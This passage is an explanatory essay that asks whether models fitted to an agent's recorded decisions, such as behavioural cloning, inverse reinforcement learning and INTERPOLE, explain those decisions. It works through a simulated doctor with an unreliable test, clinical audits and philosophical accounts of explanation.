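# Does imitating an agent's behaviour explain it?

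## An agent's choices and the models fitted to them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from a record of someone else's decisions. Most people who use it want a program that can do the same task, as when an engineer trains a robot on an operator's movements. Others want to understand whoever made the decisions. A hospital may have years of test orders and diagnoses but no account of the reasoning behind them, and a model that reproduces the decisions seems like a way to uncover that reasoning. Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) proposed this for medical diagnosis in *Explaining by Imitating*. However, a model can reproduce all of a doctor's choices without explaining why she made them.

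### A doctor and an unreliable test

Take a doctor who sees one patient at a time. The patient is either healthy or sick and stays that way throughout, and the doctor cannot see which. She can run a test, announce "healthy" or announce "sick", and an announcement closes the case. The test is a poor one. It comes back positive for 40% of healthy patients and negative for 40% of sick ones. Half of all patients are sick, so she starts every case at 50%. (These numbers come from a simulated clinic that Hüyük and colleagues built. Her habits, which come next, are a tidy invention.)

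If the first two results are both negative, she always announces "healthy". If both are positive, she announces "sick". If they disagree, she keeps testing until she has two more of one result than of the other.

The doctor is an agent, which here means anything that repeatedly observes and acts, including an animal or a program. Her observations are the test results, and her actions are testing and announcing. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does given what she has observed. This doctor always does the same thing after the same observations, but a policy may also be probabilistic. After two negatives, another doctor might announce "healthy" nine times in ten and test again otherwise.

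What should she think after a negative result? Picture 100 patients, 50 of them healthy and 50 sick, and test each of them once. The test comes back negative for 30 of the healthy patients and for 20 of the sick ones. Of the 50 people with a negative result, then, 30 are healthy, and the doctor's belief in "healthy" should rise from 50% to 60%. Test those 50 again. Now 18 healthy people and 8 sick ones get a second negative, and 18 out of 26 is 69%. A third negative would bring her to 77%. If b is her belief in "healthy" before a negative result, Bayes' rule gives the belief after it:

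new belief = 0.6 × b / (0.6 × b + 0.4 × (1 − b))

For a positive result, 0.6 and 0.4 are swapped. Each negative multiplies the odds that the patient is healthy by 1.5 and each positive divides them by 1.5, so opposite results cancel and their order doesn't matter. A patient with a positive followed by two negatives has a 60% chance of being healthy, and the doctor tests again. Reaching 90% would take six negatives in a row.

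In this technical sense, a belief is the whole set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possible states of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the general theory using the example of a robot finding its way round an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Their formula for updating a belief has the same form as the doctor's, with an extra term for the chance that the world has changed since the last observation. The doctor's patients do not change, so her formula doesn't need this term. They divide the agent into one part that turns the old belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief, and another that uses that belief to choose an action.

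Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent should keep track of probabilities, not just the most likely state, because it has to take account of how unsure it is. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to press on. Similarly, "healthy" is the most likely state after one negative result and after two, but the doctor acts differently in the two cases. Kaelbling and colleagues also point out that a belief, if the agent computes it properly, contains all the information from the past that bears on the present state, so the doctor could throw away the list of results and keep only the percentage.

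A real agent need not update like this. A doctor who trusted her test too much would reach a higher figure after the same two negative results.

A reward is a number that scores an action taken in a given state, and a cost is a negative reward. Planning means using the rewards and a description of how the world behaves to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Suppose that a test costs 1 unit, a wrong announcement costs 40 and a right one costs nothing. The doctor could announce at once, or keep testing until one kind of result leads by one, two or three.

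| Lead she waits for | Average number of tests | Chance of a wrong announcement | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 20.0 |
| One | 1 | 40% | 17.0 |
| Two | 3.8 | 31% | 16.2 |
| Three | 8.1 | 23% | 17.3 |

Waiting for a lead of two costs the least, a lead of three costs more, and longer leads cost more still. So a perfect planner with these costs would do exactly what the doctor does. A test does not itself help the patient, so it is worth its cost only through its effect on the doctor's belief. The theory of Kaelbling and colleagues has no separate category for such actions, because it includes what an action reveals in the same calculation as what it costs and what it changes.

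### Two ways to fit a model to her files

Suppose an analyst has only the doctor's files. One file records two negative results and then "healthy". Another records a negative, a positive, two more negatives and then "healthy". Researchers call such records demonstrations. They don't include the doctor's beliefs or her costs. The analyst fits a model to the files by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable under the model.

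The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which predicts the doctor's next action from what she has seen so far. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes it as learning a mapping directly from inputs to actions. How well the clone copies her depends heavily on what the analyst counts as the input. A clone that uses only the latest result copies this doctor badly, because it cannot tell a first negative from a second. The best it can do on her files is to announce "healthy" after a random 26% of negatives and test again after the rest.

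So the clone needs a memory. Hüyük and colleagues built one as a recurrent neural network, a network that carries numbers forward from one step to the next. It took in the whole history of a case and put out a probability for each possible action, and training adjusted it to raise the probability of whatever the doctor had in fact done. With enough of our doctor's files, such a network would come to behave like a short list:

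- no results yet, or as many negatives as positives: test;
- one more negative than positives, or one more positive than negatives: test;
- two more negatives than positives: announce "healthy";
- two more positives than negatives: announce "sick".

This is her policy, and a program that followed it could take over the clinic without any patient noticing. The list includes neither the 69% nor how bad a mistake would be. The network must track the lead in some form to predict so well, but the analyst would find that information spread over dozens of unlabelled numbers. Hüyük and colleagues call the internal states of such networks a black box for this reason.

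Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise, whereas a planner starts from a reward and works out the behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* states the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, so the analyst has to assume that the doctor chooses the best policy by her own standards. For the simplest version of the calculation, he must also assume that she knows the test's error rates, updates her belief correctly, and minds both kinds of mistake equally.

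Under these assumptions, the analyst can use the files to estimate how much the doctor wants to avoid a misdiagnosis. Waiting for a lead of two is the best policy when a wrong announcement is between about 31 and 54 times as bad as a test. If it were less bad than that, she would do better to announce after the first result, and if it were worse, she should hold out for a lead of three. So she acts as if avoiding one misdiagnosis is worth between about 31 and 54 tests. This estimate doesn't include what she does after two negatives. To recover that, the analyst has to plan, which means working out the best policy given the estimate.

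The price can only be narrowed to a range, and more files of the same kind would not narrow it further, because every value in the range leads to the same choices. Without further assumptions, the reward is even less constrained. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" this doctor and any other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

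One could also fit other things. INTERPOLE, a method from Hüyük and colleagues, estimates how the doctor updates her beliefs together with a rule for acting on them, and leaves reward out.

### What someone who asks "why" wants to know

Suppose somebody asks why the doctor announced "healthy". Philosophers of science distinguish the fact to be explained (the explanandum) from whatever explains it (the explanans). Here the explanandum is the doctor's announcement at a certain moment. The explanans might include the two negative results, her belief of 69%, or the cost of another test. Which of these belongs in the answer depends on something the person asking hasn't specified.

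A cause of an event does not always explain it. Lipton's example in *Making a Difference* is a fire. The oxygen and the spark both caused it, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton proposes that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that changing the "that" can change the right answer. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It cannot explain why India, rather than another country that suffered the same drought, had a famine. India's failure to build up food reserves might explain that. Lipton calls the thing that did not happen the foil, and holds that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the event and the foil.

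The doctor's announcement has several foils.

Why "healthy" rather than "sick"? Because the results were negative. A worried relative would probably be content with that.

She closed this case and left the patient next door waiting because this patient had two negative results and the neighbour had one negative and one positive.

An auditor who notices that the doctor is wrong about 31% of the time might ask why she stopped now rather than test again. The negative result alone doesn't explain it, because the previous result was also negative and she tested again after that one. She stopped because the second negative raised her confidence from 60% to 69%, but the auditor will also want to know why 69% was enough when 60% was not. With the costs used earlier, announcing at 60% has an expected cost of 16.0 and testing again has one of 15.2, so she tests again. At 69%, the expected cost is 12.3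 for announcing and 12.9 for testing again, so she stops.

People seldom state the foil. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on research in the social sciences, listeners are good at guessing it, because people mostly ask about what surprised them and the foil is what they had expected. Designers of automated systems now use the same idea. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers a vehicle that drove down one road, finds that the trip would have taken longer on another, and explains the choice by the time saved. The calculation at 69% uses the same method to show what would have gone worse if the doctor had tested again.

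Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation has a foil, an alternative with which the actual outcome is contrasted. Shan reviews the dispute in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, using the example of a piece of copper that burned green. Someone who asks why it did so may mean why green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not burning, or why this sample rather than the others, and each question needs a different answer. Bas van Fraassen concluded that a why-question always involves a set of alternatives. His opponents reply that a person might simply want to know what makes the flame green, without thinking of yellow. Shan judges that neither side has made its case. The dispute matters little in the doctor's case, because she had three possible actions and took one, so the other two can serve as foils.

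The analyst can use either model to answer the auditor. From the clone, he can report that this doctor always stops testing at a lead of two and never at a lead of one. That is true, but the auditor may feel that it only restates her question in general form. From inverse reinforcement learning, he can report that another test would have cost more than the mistakes it prevented. That sounds much more like a reason, but it rests on assumptions about the doctor that nobody found in her files.

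Hüyük and colleagues raise two questions about explanations of this sort. The first, explainability, is what standard makes a fitted model the most plausible explanation of what the doctor did. The second, directness, is whether the explanation gives the rule for her actions, like the clone's list, or a goal from which someone must still compute the actions, like the weight placed on avoiding a misdiagnosis.

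## A method that claims to explain by imitating

A clone of the doctor leaves out her beliefs, and the simplest kind of inverse reinforcement learning assumes they are correct. INTERPOLE, short for "interpretable policy learning", uses the files to estimate her beliefs and the rule by which she acts on them. Hüyük and colleagues presented the method and their experiments with it at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference.

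### From observations to beliefs to actions

The analyst has to name the possible states in advance, such as "healthy" and "sick". INTERPOLE then assumes that the agent holds a belief over these states and updates it by Bayes' rule, using three things that the analyst doesn't know:

- b₁, the belief with which she starts a case;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability, in her view, that a patient in state s moves to state s′ after action a;
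- O(z | a, s′), the probability, in her view, of observing z after action a if the patient is in state s′.

After action a and observation z, her new belief in state s′ is proportional to

O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over every state the patient might have been in before, and dividing by the total makes the new beliefs add up to 100%. For the doctor, this reduces to the formula that took her from 50% to 60%. Kaelbling and colleagues used the same update for their robot, but with the real probabilities of its world. In INTERPOLE, T and O are the probabilities the agent believes in. If a doctor thinks the test misses one sick patient in ten, the corresponding entry in her O is 0.1, even if the test really misses four in ten. Hüyük and colleagues call this update rule the agent's "decision dynamics".

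The other half of the model turns beliefs into actions. Each action a has a mean vector μₐ, which is a point on the same scale as the beliefs. The closer the agent's belief lies to an action's mean vector, the more probable that action is:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

Here ‖b − μₐ‖² is the squared distance between the two points, summed over the states, and η sets how strictly the agent keeps to the nearest action.

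For example, the doctor's mean vectors could be 50% "healthy" for testing, 80% for announcing "healthy" and 20% for announcing "sick". The decision boundary between testing and announcing "healthy" is then halfway between their mean vectors, at 65%. One negative result puts her belief in "healthy" at 60%, on the testing side, and a second raises it to 69%, on the announcing side. With η at 100, she announces "healthy" about 0.25% of the time after one negative result and more than 99% of the time after two. With η at 20, she is much less predictable, and the figures are 23% and 73%.

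A mean vector need not be a belief that anyone could hold. In their simulated clinic, Hüyük and colleagues put the mean vector for testing at 50% and the one for each announcement at 130%, so the boundaries fell halfway between, at 90%. Only the boundary's position and how sharply behaviour changes there matter. Moving two mean vectors apart sharpens the change, as does increasing η. The formula contains no costs or rewards, and nothing in it requires the boundary to be in a sensible place.

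### Fitting beliefs and choices together

INTERPOLE looks for the values of b₁, T, O, η and the mean vectors that make the files most probable. For one case, the probability of the recorded actions and observations, together with a particular sequence of hidden states s₁, s₂ and so on, is

∏ₜ π(aₜ | bₜ) × b₁(s₁) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × O(zₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The product of the π terms is the action likelihood, which measures how well the model fits what the doctor did. The terms after it make up the observation likelihood, which measures the model's fit to the results she got.

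One file contains two negatives followed by "healthy". The doctor tests when the probability that the patient is healthy is 50%, tests again at 60% and announces at 69%. With the mean vectors above and η at 100, this sequence of actions has a probability of 0.99. The file doesn't record the patient's state, so the analyst adds the probabilities for both states. The probability that the patient is healthy and gets two negatives is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, and the probability that the patient is sick and gets two negatives is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, for a total of 0.26. The likelihood of the whole file is 0.99 × 0.26, or just under 0.26. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all the files and adjusts the parameters to raise the product.

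The adjustment is difficult because nobody knows the hidden states. INTERPOLE uses a version of expectation-maximisation, or EM. Starting from a random guess at the parameters, it works out how probable each sequence of hidden states is, given the files, and uses these probabilities to average the logarithm of the likelihood. It then adds the logarithm of a prior, which is a probability given to each set of parameters before anyone looks at the files, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that raises the total. It repeats these steps until it can find no further improvement. Textbook EM finds the best parameters at each round, whereas INTERPOLE only has to find better ones. Like any search that moves only to better parameters, it may stop at a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

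T and O appear in both parts of the product because they predict the test results and also determine the beliefs the agent acts on. Her choices can therefore reveal how she reads the test.

Another doctor believes that the test is positive for only 20% of healthy patients, when the real figure is 40%, so she gives positive results too much weight. By her estimate, each negative doubles the odds that the patient is healthy, and each positive divides them by three. She announces "healthy" once she is 75% sure. Two negatives bring her to 80%, so she announces "healthy". A negative, a positive and two more negatives bring her only to 73%, so she tests again.

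An analyst who uses the real error rates computes 69% for both histories. The agent seems to hold the same belief each time but acts differently, and he can only attribute the difference to chance. If he lets the error rates vary, he can find values that put the two histories on opposite sides of a boundary, which makes her choices far more probable under his model.

The test results, by contrast, favour the true error rate. Healthy patients test positive 40% of the time, so an assumed rate of 20% makes the results in the files less probable. Since INTERPOLE maximises the product of the two likelihoods, its estimate is a compromise between the error rates that best fit her choices and those that best fit the results. Hüyük and colleagues note that someone interested only in the true environment would use the observation likelihood alone. They say INTERPOLE learns how the agent effectively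 reasons, which need not match the environment. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the estimate will reflect only her beliefs. How close it comes to them depends on how much her choices reveal. In a simulation with a doctor who misjudged the test, her choices revealed enough for INTERPOLE to come close to her view of it.

### A simulated doctor whose beliefs are known

An estimate of somebody's beliefs is hard to check because the files don't contain the beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues therefore simulated doctors whose beliefs they had set. The doctors worked in the clinic with the 40% error rates, knew those rates, updated their beliefs correctly and aimed to stop at 90% confidence. Each method learned from 100 cases.

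The comparison methods were a cloning network and three methods that, like INTERPOLE, use beliefs. Two of the three first fitted a model of the environment to the observations and held it fixed. One of these then fitted mean vectors, as INTERPOLE does, and the other fitted a reward. The third method estimated the environment and the reward together, but drew its candidate environments from those that were plausible given the observations alone.

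| Method | Belief mismatch (thousandths) | Policy mismatch (thousandths) | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.38 |
| Environment and reward together | 26.1 | 2.1 | 5.42 |
| Cloning network | none to measure | 6.7 | 5.91 |
| Environment, then mean vectors | 42.7 | 47.9 | 6.34 |
| Environment, then reward | 42.7 | 62.1 | 6.41 |

Belief mismatch measures how far the estimated beliefs are from the real ones over a case, and policy mismatch does the same for the action probabilities. Both are zero for a perfect match. Stopping-time error compares when the model and the doctor close a case. The five methods have similar stopping-time errors, but the rivals are about 40 to 70 times worse than INTERPOLE on belief mismatch, although the figure of 42.7 has a spread of plus or minus 34. An analyst who compared only stopping times could hardly have told which method had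 the beliefs right.

These doctors' beliefs about the test were correct, so the rival methods that fitted the environment first were estimating the right error rates. Their estimates were inaccurate, probably because 100 cases of unreliable results, with the patients' states hidden, give little evidence of those rates. INTERPOLE also used the doctors' choices as evidence.

The test also favoured INTERPOLE, because Hüyük and colleagues generated the doctors' behaviour with its own formula for actions and treated both T and η as known. The simulation therefore shows that the search can recover an agent's beliefs when the agent fits the model's assumptions, but it can't show that real doctors fit them.

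### Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease

To study real decisions, Hüyük and colleagues used records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research database, for 1,737 patients with visits every six months. After filtering, 1,626 remained, typically with three consecutive visits each. The model's states were normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit, the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan of the brain. The observations were a dementia rating at every visit and, if there had been a scan, the size of the hippocampus.

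The predictions were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of a scan to a random visit at which the doctor ordered one than to a random visit at which she didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. INTERPOLE scored 0.60, the cloning network 0.61 and the other three methods between 0.51 and 0.54. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that using a model people can interpret loses little if any accuracy. But the network was a weak predictor too, so matching it doesn't mean much. INTERPOLE left most of the difference between visits with a scan and visits without one unexplained.

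They nevertheless used the fitted model to audit individual decisions. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although a scan was by far the more likely choice under the estimated policy. A scan at the third visit then raised the estimated belief in cognitive impairment to near-certainty, which they thought the doctor could have reached 12 months earlier. They counted a diagnosis as belated if the doctor skipped a scan that was the more likely choice under the model, and a later scan raised the estimated belief in some diagnosis to at least 90%. By this definition, 6.5% of patients had a belated diagnosis.

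They also looked for scans that might have been unnecessary. A scan whose result changed nothing may still have been worth doing, because a different result might have changed a great deal. With an estimate of the decision dynamics, one can calculate what the doctor would have believed after each possible result. For one patient with a scan at every visit, two of the scans had little effect on the estimated beliefs, but a different result could have moved those beliefs sharply towards mild cognitive impairment. Hüyük and colleagues therefore counted only scans that made no significant difference to the beliefs and could not have made one. These came to 19% of all scans. The share was 26% among patients who showed signs of impairment or dementia from their first visit, and they suggest this may be because doctors monitor these patients more closely.

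The figures are of a kind that hospitals would want, but they rest on estimates that nobody could check. "Belated" means that a doctor departed from the typical policy, as estimated by a model that predicts scans only slightly better than chance. The doctor may have had a reason that the model cannot represent. The 90% confidence is also the model's estimate, not something a doctor reported. For scans, the cut-off for a significant change was half a standard deviation below the average change, so some scans will tend to fall below it even if scans are generally worth having.

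The choice of states also matters. One clinician who commented on the work pointed out that guidelines recommend MRI to rule out other causes of the symptoms, such as those that need surgery. A model whose only states are normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia could well class a scan as uninformative when it was useful for ruling out a tumour.

Even the descriptive statistics appear inconsistent. Hüyük and colleagues report belated diagnoses for 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men. Women made up 45% of the patients, so about half of the belated cases should be women, but another of their tables puts the share at 39%.

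Hüyük and colleagues claim much less for INTERPOLE than the phrase "explaining by imitating" might suggest. They say that it "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent". They offer an interpretable account of how the agent is "effectively" behaving, to serve as a yardstick for comparing patients and groups. They leave belief and policy mismatch out of the Alzheimer's results because they had no access to the doctors' actual beliefs or policies.

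### What later methods added

Later methods predicted the same MRI orders better. *POETREE* (2022), from the same laboratory, replaces beliefs with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the patient, and the route through it depends on the patient's history. It scored 0.62. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2023) fits a simple weighted sum of the latest measurements, with weights that change as the history grows, and scored 0.72. That paper also lists 0.66 for ordinary logistic regression and two scores for INTERPOLE, the published 0.60 and a worse-than-guessing 0.44 from the work on POETREE. The evaluations may differ in their details, but the orders clearly contained patterns that INTERPOLE had missed, and simple, readable models could pick up some of them.

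The new method also describes the doctors differently. Hüyük and colleagues illustrate their policy with a patient who seems to be sliding from mild impairment towards dementia and therefore gets a scan at every visit. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, a high dementia rating at the first two visits makes a scan less likely, supposedly because the doctor already has strong evidence and would learn little more. Both could be true of different patients. But although both models are easy to read, an administrator would get a different impression from each of how doctors respond to signs of dementia.

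By 2025, simple models could sometimes copy treatment decisions as well as a neural network. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis and of sepsis. For arthritis, one tree predicted the initial drug, another predicted whether the patient would later switch, and a third predicted the new drug. Together, the trees scored 0.95, against 0.92 for a recurrent network that saw the patient's whole history. For sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continually and treatment divides less naturally into these steps, the same combination scored 0.87 and the network 0.88.

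These scores are far above 0.60, but the task is different. Arthritis patients usually stay on the drug they already take, and in one large group of patients the tree puts the chance of a switch below 7%, so a model can score well by mostly predicting that patients will stay on their current drug. Matsson and colleagues also assume that their data come from many practitioners, and they describe the resulting policy as acting like the majority of clinicians. That suits their aim of finding treatment policies worth recommending, but it helps less with understanding a particular doctor, because the majority's habits may not match those of any one doctor. The Alzheimer's study has the same problem because it fits a single set of beliefs and boundaries to all the decisions in the database.

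Other researchers have tried to combine rules with goals. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making*, assume that an expert minimises a perceived cost but also likes to follow certain rules. A production planner, for example, might bring in a second machine only when the first is running above a certain rate. The model chooses the decision x and the set of rules to follow so as to minimise

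cost of x − Σᵣ dᵣzᵣ

where zᵣ is 1 if the planner follows rule r and 0 if she doesn't, and dᵣ is what following it is worth to her. She breaks a rule when the saving is larger than dᵣ. To fit the costs and the values of dᵣ, the method compares each recorded decision with the cheapest one she could have made, and makes the difference as small as it can. In three case studies (staff shifts, production planning and delivery routes), Holani and colleagues found that modelling costs and rules together led to better predictions. The analyst has to supply the candidate rules, though, so the method can't discover a rule that nobody thought to include.

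INTERPOLE depends on the analyst in a similar way, because the analyst chooses the states. Hüyük and colleagues defend this by saying that they want the states doctors reason with, and that the medical literature usually makes these clear. *AutoToM* (2025), which infers people's beliefs and goals from what they do, leaves more of the choice to the program, which proposes a model of the relevant mental variables and revises it as it goes along. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) instead ask the person who gives the demonstrations. Users taught a program to drive in a racing game. Their instructions determined the structure of the policy, and their driving then set its parameters. In a study with 34 people, this produced more robust policies than a generic imitation method. A doctor could likewise tell the analyst what she looks at, although her account of her reasoning might be wrong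 too.

INTERPOLE uses the same mean vectors throughout a case, so the same belief always leads to the same probabilities of action. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. It argues that a clinician's intent changes as the patient's condition progresses, and that one patient's record may therefore contain several policies. A model with fixed boundaries might then represent a change of aim as a change of belief, or as noise.

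The other assumption is that the files show what the doctor did. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The records don't include when clinicians intervened, so the paper infers an action whenever a control setting changes by more than a threshold that physicians chose. Smaller adjustments don't count as actions, and neither does a carefully considered decision to leave the settings alone.

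When the agent is a program, researchers can give it a policy that is readable in itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such a policy from a readable surrogate, a second policy trained to imitate an opaque one. If a hospital adopted one of the arthritis trees as its policy, the tree would state that policy exactly, but a model of a human doctor can only be a surrogate, and it will be wrong in places. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) tries to control where the errors fall when it builds a surrogate for a trained network. The surrogate copies the network closely where the choice of action has a large effect on the long-term outcome, and approximates it more simply elsewhere. This requires an estimate of how much better one action is than another, which researchers can get for a trained network. The doctor's files contain no such estimate, so a model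 fitted to them gives a routine choice as much weight as one on which a patient's life depends.

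## Reproducing choices and explaining them

Researchers judged most of these methods by how well they predicted an agent's choices, since the choices were all they had to compare with. Suppose that some model got every choice right. Would it then explain the agent? One argument for saying yes goes like this:

1. A model that predicts all of an agent's choices captures what governs them.
2. To state what governs the choices is to explain them.
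3. So the model explains the choices.

Philosophers had counterexamples to both premises decades before anyone fitted a neural network to doctors' records.

### A table with an answer for everything

The counterexample to the first premise comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that passes for a person in conversation. People can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that could take place in an hour is finite. Block supposes that programmers list them all and keep those in which the second speaker's replies make sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that opens with the three lines typed so far, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are as sensible as a person's,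 but the machine only looks them up, and Block concludes that any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

Block was writing about intelligence, but the same method works for the doctor with the unreliable test. Up to 20 test results can form about 2.1 million sequences, but only about 6,000 of them come up, because she closes the case before the others can occur. An analyst who watched her for long enough could record in a table what she does after each one. Fewer than one case in a thousand takes more than 20 tests, so the table would predict almost everything she does. It would not contain her beliefs, the test's error rates or even her rule of waiting for a lead of two.

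The table is still somewhat useful for answering why. By comparing two rows, the analyst can report that she announced "healthy" after two negatives but would have tested again if the second result had been positive. But nothing in the table connects one row with another, so if he had miscopied a row, the other 6,000 would give him no reason to suspect it. Anybody who knew her rule would spot the mistake.

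A defender of the argument could accept all this and take "what governs her choices" to mean only the regularity that links what she has seen to what she does. The table does capture that regularity, so the first premise still holds. But the second premise now makes a stronger claim, because it implies that stating a regularity is enough to explain her choices.

### Predictions that do not explain

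An influential theory of explanation implied just that. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Applied to the doctor, the deduction would run:

- she announces "healthy" whenever negatives lead by two;
- in this case, negatives led by two;
- so she announced "healthy".

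Anyone who knew the first two lines beforehand could have predicted the third. Hempel held that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. He probably would not have called one doctor's habit a law, but if he was right that the two share a form, a model that predicts her choices from a true generalisation comes close to explaining them.

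The usual counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole and the position of the sun, which also explain it. One can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The doctor's files allow the same backward deduction. Whenever she announces "healthy", the last two results were negative, so an analyst who knows only her announcement can work out those results, but the announcement doesn't explain them.

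Bas van Fraassen answered with a story in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. Van Fraassen suggests that the shadow does help to explain the height in this case. One could object that the builder's wish explains it, not the shadow. Either way, the story works only because somebody wanted the shadow to fall there, whereas nobody orders tests to get a particular announcement.

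A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Hempel discussed a medical example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). In measles, small white spots appear inside the cheeks before the rash, so a doctor who sees them can predict the rash, but the infection causes both. By then Hempel was defending only half of his thesis. He still thought that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he admitted that it was open to question whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

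Models of behaviour can easily rely on signals that predict a decision without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Suppose that the doctor always asks for the next patient's file just before she announces a diagnosis, and that the records include these requests. A clone could then predict her announcements perfectly from the requests. But both come from her decision to close the case, and handing her the next file unasked would not make her close it. The clone's accuracy would not show that the requests don't cause the announcements.

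For some purposes this wouldn't matter. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses London's argument that medicine often does without explanations. Clinicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks they should choose treatments, and algorithms, by whether trials show that they are effective. Buijsman replies that those clinicians could still explain their decision to prescribe it, for instance by saying that it had helped patients with similar symptoms. A hospital that wants a clone to take over the clinic may likewise care only about its track record. But an auditor who asks why the doctor stopped testing wants an explanation of that decision, which a good track record doesn't provide.

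### Small models and new cases

The best reply to Block is that nobody could build his table. It would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, and he claimed only that it was possible in principle. An analyst working from ordinary files can't build a complete table either, because the files never contain every history. If he fits a compact model to a few hundred cases and it correctly predicts histories outside those cases, the model must have captured some pattern. The four-line list of the doctor's rule covers every sequence of results, however long.

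This does rule out lookup tables. It doesn't rule out barometers, which predict storms that have not happened yet. The rule "she announces when she has just asked for the next file" is shorter than the four-line list and works equally well for new patients. (Whether shortness by itself makes an explanation more plausible is a further question.)

The kind of new case the model can predict also matters. New patients at the same clinic are an easy case. Suppose instead that the clinic buys a better test, which is wrong for only 10% of patients, so a single negative result makes the doctor 90% sure that the patient is healthy. Two compact rules fit all her old files but predict different choices here. If she stops as soon as she is 65% sure, she will announce after that one result. If she waits for a lead of two, she will test again.

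### A language model trained on ten million choices

Centaur has probably been tested on a wider range of new cases than any other model of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. The New York Times (2025) reported that Binz could not modify such models until Meta released Llama for anyone to download, because their creators kept the code private.

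Binz and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments and wrote out each participant's session in plain English. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and the points it earned. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then fine-tuned Llama on it, meaning they continued its training on this narrower material. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only errors in predicting people's choices counted in training, so Centaur wasn't trained to write the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

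The researchers trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69. They compared the model with Llama without the extra training and with specialised cognitive models, each designed by psychologists for one kind of task.

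| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, after training without any three-machine task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On the first line, 0.44 means that the typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was 64%, and 0.56 means that it was 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. For the second line, Binz and colleagues used the two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two places and a second choice there may bring a reward. The task distinguishes people who repeat rewarded choices from people who plan ahead. Its story was about spaceships and planets in the training data and magic carpets in the test data.

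The later lines are less impressive than they look. With three machines, the specialised model scored hardly better than assigning each machine equal probability, which scores 1.10, so it was easy to beat. The logical-reasoning items came from a law school admission test. If they kept that test's usual five options, assigning each option equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

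Even so, Centaur is clearly more than a table of its training data. Binz and colleagues found that its uncertainty about a choice predicted people's response times better than Llama's or the specialised models' did. But Centaur isn't compact. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) complain in *Not Even Wrong* that the model is 14 million times larger than its data, though their own figures (70 billion parameters of 16 bits, 10 million choices of at most 5 bits) give a ratio of about 22,000. Even the parameters that Binz and colleagues added number about 105 million, or ten for every recorded choice.

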